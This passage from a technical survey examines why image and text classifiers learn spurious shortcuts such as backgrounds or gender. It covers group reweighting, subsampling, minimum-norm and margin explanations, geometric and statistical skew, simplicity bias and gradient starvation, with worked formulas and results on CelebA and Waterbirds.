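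### Experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds

In 2020, the same researchers used real photographs to test the effect of model size. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender, they trained residual networks with widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, applied up to 10,000 random ReLU features and trained only the readout. They trained all these models with the reweighted loss.

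| | Best small model, worst-group test error | Models with zero training error, worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% at best |

The small models did not fit their training sets, with worst-group training errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. The large models correctly classified every training image of a blond man or a waterbird on land, yet these groups had the highest test error rates. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

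Without group reweighting, model size made little difference to worst-group error, which was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds for both small and large models. The small models' advantage therefore came from combining limited capacity with reweighting.

Strong spurious correlations still cause large failures under standard training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy below 10% on unseen data in several cases. When the confounding feature was simple, such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark, models relied on it almost exclusively.

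### Why group weights stop mattering

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a constant c. At large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and

c × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c))

Counting an example 100 times as heavily is equivalent to subtracting 4.6 from its margin. This makes a large difference when margins are around 5, but on separable data the margins grow without limit, so a fixed subtraction eventually becomes negligible. The readout converges to the same max-margin direction with or without group weights. With squared loss, group weights have no effect once every error is zero, because they only multiply the errors.

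The formula for the squared norm does not include group weights, so each minority example counts once in the sum, as in an unweighted loss. An overparameterised classifier trained with group weights therefore ends up behaving like a small classifier trained without them.

Subsampling does change the solution, because it removes terms from the sum. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained with reweighting on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size, so larger models did better on the worst group. But it raised the average error, which was only 4.6% for a large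 network trained on the full CelebA data without weights.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) makes the same point about support vectors and concludes that reweighting needs regularisation to affect the final classifier. In its experiments, reweighting sometimes got worse over long training runs, while subsampling was steadier.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed a sharper version of this decline in pretrained networks. They balanced the classes (such as blond and non-blond) rather than the groups, either by giving the smaller class more weight or by sampling it more often. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy eventually collapsed to about its level without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within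 the smaller class. Stopping early appeared to prevent the collapse, which fits the calculation above, since group weights have the most influence while margins are small.

Balancing classes by randomly discarding examples from the larger class can lower worst-group accuracy if it removes rare examples. This happened in Waterbirds, which has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, because balancing the classes discarded most of the rare landbirds on water. In CelebA, the only small minority is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so the same procedure kept all of them and worst-group accuracy rose.

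The gain from subsampling comes from changing the proportions of the groups, since training on less data does not help by itself. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds without balancing the groups. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy dropped substantially.

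Group weights keep their effect when the model cannot separate its data. This is common when researchers retrain only the last layer of a network on held-out examples. For this case Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that equalises the errors of two classes under squared loss. If the rare class has share π of the data, the common class has share 1 − π, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight on the rare class should be

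(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for the size of the model. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the correct one is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors, even if δ is well below 1.

Where the formula applies, weighting is better than subsampling. With the same π and δ, and each class mean two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the formula gives a worst-class error of 5.5% with the correct weight and 9.1% with subsampling, which discards 60% of the examples. The advantage that Sagawa and colleagues found for subsampling is therefore specific to models that can fit every training example.

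### Discarding data without memorisation

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give an explanation for the success of subsampling that does not involve memorising. The max-margin classifier lies midway between the outermost points of the two classes, and larger groups tend to have more extreme outermost points. For example, the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. The majority groups therefore extend further towards the boundary than the minority groups, which tilts the boundary.

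When features are normally distributed, the samples of a large group extend further than those of a small one. If this difference is large enough compared with the strength of the spurious feature, the max-margin classifier provably converges to the one it would learn without the minority. This result assumes that the classes move further apart as the dataset grows, because otherwise a linear readout could not keep separating them. Subsampling makes the groups extend equally far and lowers the worst-group error. If the features are uniformly distributed, large and small groups extend to the same fixed edge, and the classifier converges to the core feature without subsampling, however unequal the groups are.

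The researchers finetuned a pretrained network and retrained its readout on group-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. They then reduced the representation to four numbers per image, far too few to memorise thousands of photographs individually. Accuracy rose by almost as much, from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA.

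So memorisation in the readout cannot fully explain why subsampling works. But this experiment does not establish that extreme values are the reason either, because a readout that minimises the average loss on unbalanced data favours the majority even when it cannot separate the classes, and the network had learned the four features from the full training set.

### Fitting every example can rule out the core feature

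Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no training method avoids this problem, even if it has a preference other than small weights. Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. The core feature has the same relation to the label in both, but the spurious feature's relation to the label differs. They score a classifier by its robust error, which is its highest error across all strengths of the spurious relation from −1 to 1.

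They show that three things can hold at once, each with probability at least 99%. A classifier that fits every training example with a clear margin is easy to find. Any such classifier that a learning rule produces from the data has robust error of at least 50%. A two-stage method that doesn't fit every example achieves robust error as low as desired.

This happens because the learner has no information about which directions in the input are core, spurious or noise. In a space with many more dimensions than examples, weight outside the span of the training examples has almost no effect on new inputs, so any useful classifier is a weighted sum of those examples. To fit an example individually, the learner has to add a multiple of it to the weights, which adds its spurious feature as well as its noise. In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, the noise features are separate, so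 a readout could memorise examples without changing its weight on the spurious feature.

A classifier that uses only the core feature would also fit the whole training set in this setting, but the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the many others that fit equally well. The theorem guarantees only that such settings exist, and it generally requires the core signal to be weaker than the spurious one. The two signals can be similarly strong if one environment has far fewer examples or if the classifier must have a large margin.

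The two-stage method first trains one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose a combination of their outputs that gives positively labelled examples the same average score in both environments. The second stage learns only two numbers, so it has no capacity to memorise.

In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, five existing methods for learning invariant classifiers improved on ordinary training in low dimensions, but their advantage faded once they could fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, a penalty on the difference in error between backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 random features, where the model reached zero training error. With the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average at every model size. Wald and colleagues place subsampling among the methods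 that avoid fitting all the data, because a classifier trained on a subset can misclassify the discarded examples.

### Do larger models do worse?

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language models and found no setting in which larger models did worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A pretrained residual network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Models trained from scratch got neither better nor worse with size.

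Pham and colleagues trained all of these models without group weights. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that, without weights, performance on the worst group was poor at every model size. The two papers therefore agree where their experiments overlap. Reweighting gives small models an advantage that larger models lose, so a study without reweighting would not find that loss.

That does not explain why larger pretrained models improved. A likely reason is that they also supply better features. Increasing the size of the linear model only adds noise features and leaves the core feature unchanged, whereas a larger pretrained network may also represent the bird more clearly. This corresponds to a lower σ_core, and the table above shows how strongly the worst-group error depends on σ_core.

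LaBonte and colleagues finetuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights and found that the benefit of larger models depends on how the data are balanced. With the right form of class balancing for each dataset, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted the training set exactly, and by up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, with the most severe decline on CivilComments.

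### When a penalty on the weights increases the shortcut

All of these results concern classifiers that fit their data with the smallest possible weights. An explicit penalty shrinks the weights further. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate how such a penalty affects the use of a spurious feature in ridge regression without group weights. They combine the spurious part of one input with the core part of another, as if pasting a truck onto the blue background of a boat photograph. They define the spurious correlation learned as the covariance between the model's output on this composite and the original photograph's label, "boat".

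In their model, the label is a linear function of the core part plus independent noise. When there are more examples than weights and no penalty, the learned spurious correlation is zero on average, because least squares recovers the true weights apart from random error and the true weight on the background is zero. As the penalty grows, the spurious correlation rises from zero, reaches a maximum and falls again.

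A case with one core and one spurious feature shows why, and also makes it possible to compare this result with that of Sagawa and colleagues. Let ρ be the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute, σ² the noise variance of the core feature and τ the strength of the penalty. With plenty of data, ridge regression gives

w_spu/w_core = ρ(σ² + τ)/(1 − ρ² + τ)

Bombari and Mondelli's model corresponds to σ² = 0, because nothing obscures the core feature. The table uses ρ = 0.9, so the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of cases.

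| Penalty τ | w_spu/w_core, clean core feature | Spurious correlation learned, clean core feature | w_spu/w_core, noisy core feature (σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 3.94 |
| 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.04 |
| very large | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

When the core feature is clean, penalising the squared norm of the weights makes the model share weight between the core feature and the correlated spurious one, as minimising this norm always does. As the penalty grows, the model relies increasingly on the spurious feature relative to the core feature, although the spurious feature's effect on the output eventually falls because all the outputs shrink towards zero.

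When the core feature is noisy, the model relies heavily on the spurious feature even without a penalty, because the background provides information about the label that the blurred bird does not. A penalty reduces this reliance, but never below a ratio of 0.9. The two theories thus describe different causes of the same shortcut, and of the two, only the preference for small weights operates when the core feature fits every example.

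The penalty that works best on ordinary test data can increase a model's reliance on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and under some conditions on the features, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where the spurious correlation still rises with the penalty. Test data from the same source as the training data contain the same correlation, so using the background helps a model cope with noisy data. They also show that the spurious correlation tends to be larger when the spurious part varies mainly along a few strong directions. When they processed the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to spread the variation more evenly across directions, the model used the backgrounds less.

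Overparameterisation has the same effect as a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli studied random features φ(Vx), where V is a fixed random matrix and φ a nonlinear function, with many more features than examples. The linear part of φ preserves the ordinary similarities between inputs. The nonlinear part makes each training example more similar to itself but leaves its similarity to other examples almost unchanged. Ridge regression also adds a constant to each example's similarity to itself, so the two produce almost the same outputs on new inputs. For inputs with 2d components and n training examples, the equivalent penalty is

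(2d/n) × (strength of the nonlinear part)/(strength of the linear part)

plus a term for any explicit penalty. It stays above zero even when the explicit penalty is zero. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the equivalent penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh function, and the model learned a clear spurious correlation. For a nearly linear function it was about 0.005, and the spurious correlation almost vanished. Two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also kept a substantial spurious correlation without any penalty.

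The noise features in the model of Sagawa and colleagues work in the same way, since they add σ_noise² to each example's similarity to itself. For squared loss, memorising the training examples through these features gives the same outputs on new inputs as a ridge penalty of σ_noise². The two differ only on the training set, where ridge regression leaves errors that the overparameterised model removes by memorisation.

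This may seem to conflict with another finding by Sagawa and colleagues, that strong regularisation can help the worst group. On CelebA, they increased the penalty on the squared weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, enough to prevent large networks from fitting every training example. Worst-group error was then much lower in networks trained with group weights, but remained high in those trained without them.

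The formula for w_spu/w_core explains both results. Without group weights, a penalty can only move the ratio towards ρ, which is close to 1 when the groups are very unequal. Group weights that balance the groups reduce the effective ρ to zero, which makes the ratio zero for any penalty. The weights can do this only if the model leaves some training error. For squared loss, a penalty of λ and a group weight of c add λ/c to an example's similarity to itself, on top of the σ_noise² from the noise features. The group weight has no effect when λ = 0, and has its full effect only when λ/c is much larger than σ_noise².

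Strong regularisation did not remove the effect of model size on CelebA, where a small network still had the lowest worst-group error. On Waterbirds, the largest models did best under strong regularisation. Strong regularisation also raised the average error of large models, which was lowest with almost no penalty.

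## Shortcuts when the true feature fits every example

Sagawa and colleagues argue that the background rule has the smaller norm because the core feature is noisy, so a model that relies on the bird has to memorise many photographs. In many tasks, though, the core feature is clear enough to classify every training example. A model could then reach zero training error without memorising anything, and a shortcut would seem to offer no advantage.

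In the simplest version of such a task, using the background does not allow smaller weights. Let the bird and the background each take the values +1 and −1, as before, and let all four combinations occur in training. A readout with weight c on the bird and s on the background has a margin of c + s on the majority and c − s on the minority. Both must be at least 1, so the smallest weights are c = 1 and s = 0, however rare the minority is. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, start from the puzzle that classifiers trained on real images use the background anyway.

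Researchers designed tasks that exclude the more obvious causes of a shortcut. The core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature takes only two values, has its own coordinate in the input, and is independent of the core features among examples with the same label. In one task, a max-margin classifier had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 50,000 random ReLU features of each image and one spurious number. At test time, this number always indicated the wrong class. Test accuracy was lower when the number had correlated more strongly with the label in training. The researchers trace such failures to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

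### Geometric skew

Real images vary in how clearly they show the core feature. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images using the core features alone, the smallest norm that gave every image a margin of at least 1 grew with the number of images. They offer no proof, but suspect that larger samples contain harder examples. The squared norm in the earlier formula for related examples also rises with their number.

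Fitting a small minority group therefore takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole training set. This gap, called the geometric skew, makes a second strategy possible. A weight of 1 on a background feature of ±1 gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of −1. Adding twice w_min, the smallest core-only readout that fits the minority, raises the minority's margin to 1. If w_min puts no majority example on the wrong side, the combined readout fits every example with a squared norm of at most 1 + 4|w_min|², compared with |w_all|² for the smallest core-only readout that fits them all.

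For a small example, suppose the bird feature is 1 in clear photographs of waterbirds, but only 0.2 in one photograph over water where reeds hide most of the bird. The landbirds mirror this with negative values, and all the minority photographs are clear. The bird alone classifies every photograph correctly, but it needs a weight of 5 to give the hidden bird a margin of 1, for a squared norm of 25. With both features available, the conditions are

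0.2c + s ≥ 1 (hidden waterbird on water)

c − s ≥ 1 (clear waterbird on land)

The smallest solution is c = 1.67 and s = 0.67, with a squared norm of only 3.22. The readout cannot have memorised any examples, because it has no feature that would let it. But a new waterbird on land, equally hidden by reeds, gets an output of 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the model classifies it as a landbird. It makes the same mistake for any waterbird on land whose bird feature is below 0.4.

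The general theorem uses the ratio r = |w_min|/|w_all|. For a spurious feature of ±1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies approximately

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

The lower bound also has a correction, which is small when |w_all| is large. In the example r is 0.2, so the bounds are about 0.1 and 4, a wide range around the true value of 0.67. The bounds are more informative when r is near 0 or 1. As the minority disappears, r approaches 0 and the spurious weight must be close to 1 or more. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the spurious weight is zero.

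The same geometry can create a shortcut that is hard to notice in the images. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making about 99.9% of the training images bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. When every test image was greenish, a residual network's accuracy dropped by at least 20%. They argue that the difference between the blue and green channels is a copy of the photograph, with its sign reversed in greenish images, so it predicts the label in nearly all the training data but favours the wrong label at test time. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

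### Statistical skew

Geometric skew affects which solution training approaches, and statistical skew affects how quickly it gets there. In the task with all four combinations, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But early in training every example has about the same loss, so the majority examples dominate the updates and the classifier gives the background some weight.

For this task the weights have an exact formula. If a share p of the examples belongs to the majority, the loss is e^(−m) and the learning rate is very small, then after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate)

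c + s = ln(1 + 2pt)

c − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

With a 95% majority, this gives:

| Training time t | Weight on the bird, c | Weight on the background, s | s/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The background keeps the weight it gains, and its influence fades only because the weight on the bird continues to grow logarithmically. With a 75% majority, s/c has already fallen to 0.08 at t = 1,000. The model classifies all four training combinations correctly throughout, so again it makes errors only on less clear photographs. It misclassifies a waterbird on land when the bird feature is below s/c.

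Repeating an example changes the course of training but not the max-margin solution. Nagarajan and colleagues used this fact to separate the two skews in neural networks. They made a dataset in which each MNIST image appeared once with each value of the spurious feature, then added copies of majority examples until the majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one. A network trained on the larger dataset was more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature, although the added copies included no new images. A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same effect.

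On CIFAR-10, however, even the network trained on the balanced dataset was not fully robust, and the researchers suspect causes specific to neural networks. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva removed every source of spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors, but their classifiers still did worse on data from a new distribution. Unnoticed correlations are one possible reason. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up that interprets existing methods as remedies for the two skews, finds that the group labels in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations in the data.

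### A perfect but faint core feature

A positive weight on the background need not do much damage. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, make this criticism of the geometric account and give an example in which a linear classifier does worse than chance on the minority. Each input has three parts:

- a core feature equal to the label, +1 or −1
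- a spurious feature equal to +B or −B, whose sign agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples
- d − 2 noise features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution

They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.9, B = 10 and d = 300. A weight of 1 on the core feature alone would have been enough to classify every example correctly. The trained classifier fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 10% of the time. It classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly and about 30% of new minority examples.

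The core feature is perfect but faint. In the sense used earlier, it has a strength of 1, while the spurious feature has a strength of 100 and the noise features together have a strength of nearly 300. The effect on the minimum-norm solution is easiest to calculate with enough noise features to treat the noise vectors of different examples as orthogonal. Take 10,000 noise features, 950 majority examples and 50 minority examples. Each training margin of 1 then has three contributions:

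| | Core feature | Spurious feature | Memorised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority example | 0.026 | 0.797 | 0.177 |
| Minority example | 0.026 | −0.797 | 1.771 |

This solution has a squared norm of 0.026, compared with 0.091 for the smallest solution that ignores the spurious feature and 1 for the solution that uses only the core feature. Memorisation is therefore unnecessary, but it still reduces the norm. The memorised part is absent on a new minority example, so the typical margin there is −0.77. Every coefficient in the kernel form has the same sign as its example's label, so squared loss and logistic loss lead to the same solution.

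Puli and colleagues prove a general version for the max-margin classifier. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number in the minority. For suitable constants C₁ and C₂ and a large enough n, the spurious feature contributes more to the output than the core feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if

- k is less than n/10
- d is at least C₁k ln(3n)
- B is greater than C₂√(d/k)

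Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The proof compares the squared norms of two kinds of readout. One that uses the spurious feature and memorises the minority examples has a squared norm of about 4k/d when B is very large. Any readout that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the spurious one has a squared norm of about 10k/d or more.

Under these conditions, the noise features only have to outnumber the minority examples by a wide enough margin, because the spurious feature already classifies the majority correctly. The theorem therefore also covers some models that are not overparameterised, meaning that they have no more features than training examples. Puli and colleagues present this as the main difference between their work and earlier work.

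In the proof, however, C₁ is about 5.6 million and C₂ is about 0.7, so the spurious feature must be thousands of times larger than the core feature. When there are fewer features than examples, the theorem applies only to datasets that have more than 100 million examples and fewer than one minority example per 100 million. The simulation is better evidence that the problem occurs at ordinary sizes, but it stopped after a finite number of steps, so statistical skew may have contributed to the failure.

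An explicit penalty on the weights did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 features, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered it below its level with no penalty. This is probably because a model with a limited weight norm can reduce its loss more by using the spurious feature, which has size 10, than by using a feature of size 1.

### Losses that keep margins equal

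In this example, a classifier that uses only the core feature gives every training example the same margin. One that uses the spurious feature tends to give the majority larger margins, which the max-margin criterion permits. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are fewer features than examples, a classifier can have equal margins only if it puts all its weight on the core feature. Any weight on the spurious feature would give the majority and minority different margins, and there are too few noise features to cancel the difference exactly.

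When there are fewer features than examples, squared loss therefore leads the model to use only the core feature, because it forces every margin to 1, while logistic loss may lead it to use the spurious feature too. When there are more features than examples, more than one solution gives every example a margin of 1, and the one with the smallest norm can rely on the spurious feature, as the table shows.

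To encourage equal margins, Puli and colleagues propose four losses that fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise again. They call this approach margin control:

- σ-damp multiplies the margin m by a factor that shrinks as m grows, then applies the logistic loss to the result. With a scale parameter T, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the margin after the multiplication.)
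- σ-stitch uses the logistic loss up to a threshold u, and beyond it replaces m with 2u − m.
- marg-log adds a penalty of λ log(1 + f²) to the logistic loss, where f is the model's output.
- Spectral decoupling adds λf². Other researchers had introduced it earlier to counter gradient starvation, a different explanation of shortcuts.

In the linear example, σ-damp brought test accuracy close to 100%, and the other three losses brought it to 100%. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three standard datasets in 2023, with the range across the four losses. For the last two columns, the researchers had no group labels, even for choosing settings such as the learning rate.

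| Dataset | Logistic loss | Margin control | Logistic loss, no group labels | Margin control, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat the logistic loss on every dataset, although each figure is an average of only two runs. The theorem about equal margins does not explain these gains, because the networks were overparameterised. Puli and colleagues suggest that penalising the weights leads to a better solution among those with equal margins than among the others.

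With the logistic loss, changing the learning rate and the weight penalty also moved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 20 percentage points. The best of these networks came from the 13th pass through the data, when the training loss was still about 0.4 in both groups. Puli and colleagues conclude that large learning rates and penalties control margins. But the network was also still far from fitting its training data closely, so it may have done better because it memorised less.

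### Shortcuts under squared loss

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that models can still learn shortcuts when the loss does not reward large margins, so unequal margins are not the only cause. They analyse linear models on data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, with examples scattered around each cluster's centre. A kernel divides what such a model learns into separate directions, called eigenfunctions, and gradient descent learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

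For these data, each eigenvalue is V + a. V is the average variance within the clusters, and a is larger for directions that point towards the centres of large clusters. In the example with two features of ±1 and a 95% majority, the majority centres lie along one direction, with a = 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the minority centres along another, with a = 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. After training with squared loss on unlimited data, the margin at the centre of a cluster is a/(V + a):

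| Variance V | Margin, majority centre | Margin, minority centre | Background weight/bird weight | Minority error | Minority error, bird alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 19% | 2.3% |

Without variance, cluster size has no effect and the model uses only the bird. With a variance of 0.1, the bird alone would still classify almost every example correctly, but the model gives the background nearly a third as much weight as the bird. Squared loss penalises any output other than +1 or −1, so variation in the bird feature adds to the loss even when it does not change the predicted class.

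Lim and colleagues also prove that margin control may not help. As the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the decision boundary approaches that of squared loss, so any shortcut learned under squared loss remains. This is consistent with the linear example of Puli and colleagues, where the core feature is always exactly +1 or −1. In that example, squared loss with enough data uses only the core feature, and a strong penalty leads to the same boundary.

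The experiments are less conclusive than the theory. Lim and colleagues finetuned a pretrained residual network on Waterbirds and CelebA with the logistic loss, squared loss and spectral decoupling. Average test accuracy was about the same with all three, at 82% on Waterbirds and 95% on CelebA. They also compared the predictions with a "shortcut label", which on Waterbirds is "waterbird" only if the image shows a waterbird over water. The predictions matched this label on 83% of test images, only one point more than they matched the true label. The researchers had built the shortcut label from the network's own test predictions, which makes a match more likely. They did not compare worst-group accuracy across the losses, so the results do not rule out the improvement that Puli and colleagues measured.

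The theory shows that shortcuts do not require a preference for large margins, but a preference for small weights could still explain them. Averaged over the variation within clusters, the squared error equals the error at the cluster centres plus V|w|², so the variation has the same effect as an explicit ridge penalty of V. The weight ratios in the table match the earlier ridge formula for a clean core feature.

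The implicit bias of gradient descent plays no part in this calculation. The data are unlimited and their variation prevents an exact fit, so only one solution minimises the loss. But when an overparameterised network is trained on a finite dataset, many solutions reach zero squared loss. In the example with 10,000 noise features, the minimum-norm solution relies on the spurious feature about 30 times as much as on the core feature. The minimum-norm explanation therefore also predicts shortcuts under squared loss, and the experiments of Lim and colleagues do not separate the effect of minimum-norm bias from that of variation within clusters.

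## Simplicity and learning order as causes of shortcuts

The minimum-norm account explains shortcuts by the solution that training approaches, while other explanations focus on the training process. Networks learn some features sooner or more readily than others, and learning these can slow or prevent the learning of the rest. Statistical skew is a mild case, because the weight on the bird eventually outgrows the weight on the background. In some of the tasks below, the core feature falls much further behind, and sometimes the network never learns it.

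### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach its best accuracy using that feature alone. One piece is enough for a linear feature, where one class lies above zero and the other below. A k-slab feature, where the classes alternate in k bands, needs k − 1 pieces.

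Their main dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which determines the label by itself. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others barely changed the outputs. Yet the same networks learned the five-band features perfectly when the linear one was missing. Similarly, on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on vehicles alone.

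Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less reliable than the complex ones. When a linear feature predicted 95% of labels and seven-band features predicted all of them, networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data but 98% to 99.9% on training data. They had evidently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the bands. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight penalties did not change this.

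Shah and colleagues see a conflict between the preference for simple rules and margin maximisation, because a classifier that used all the features would keep its boundary further from the data. But gradient descent does not maximise distance in the input space, and in the case they analyse mathematically, the simple rule also has the smallest weights.

That case has a linear coordinate of ±1, a three-band coordinate with values −1, 0 and 1, and random noise in the remaining coordinates. The network has k ReLU units with fixed output weights of ±1/√k, and training uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. The theorem states that after a constant number of steps, each unit has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear coordinate and a far smaller weight on the three-band coordinate.

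Leaving the noise aside, these are the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1. On the band coordinate, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and 1. Tilting a unit's weight vector towards this coordinate raises the unit's response at one outer position and lowers it at the other, so a vector of the same length produces a smaller average response. The two accounts can be told apart only when the gap between the classes on the linear coordinate shrinks. Shah and colleagues report that their theorem still holds when this gap is much narrower than the gap on the bands, although a linear rule then needs large weights.

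These experiments depend on datasets whose features are known in advance. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature and propose one for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation may explain this preference. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. This happens because the logistic loss flattens at large margins, so examples with large margins have little influence on the updates. Once the background alone gives the majority examples a margin of 5, their gradient on the bird weight is about 75 times smaller than at the start of training.

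Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed the effect on two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight penalties and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

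They formally define feature i as starving feature j if increasing the strength of i lowers the model's response to j at the end of training. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a kernel model trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on the squared weights. The formal result therefore describes a solution with small weights, as the minimum-norm account does, and not the order in which features are learned.

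Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that squared loss avoids starvation, and under their definition it does. With a penalty of τ, the response to a feature of strength s² is proportional to s²/(s² + τ), whatever the strength of the others. But that definition treats features as independent directions in the training data, and a single direction can mix the bird with the background. A single training photograph, for instance, gives only one direction, yet the larger of the bird and background features still supplies more of the output, as calculated earlier. Squared loss can therefore avoid starvation in this sense and still favour a shortcut.

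If starvation occurs, the network should fail to learn the core feature as well as learning the spurious one. An experiment with coloured digits tested this. The digit's shape predicted the label in 75% of training images and its colour in 80% to 90%, but at test time the colour usually indicated the wrong label. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues designed against starvation. Both networks scored 9.4% on images that contained only colour, so both had learned the colour, and the second did better because it had also learned the shapes. The researchers chose the settings using the test data, so the results show that a network can learn both features, but not that one would find such a solution in practice.

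### Availability and predictivity

A feature can be "strong" because it predicts the label well or because a network can easily extract it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) criticise the theory of gradient starvation for combining the two. They call the first predictivity and define it as the share of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label. They call the second availability and vary it by multiplying the feature by a constant or by passing it through random network layers that a model must undo.

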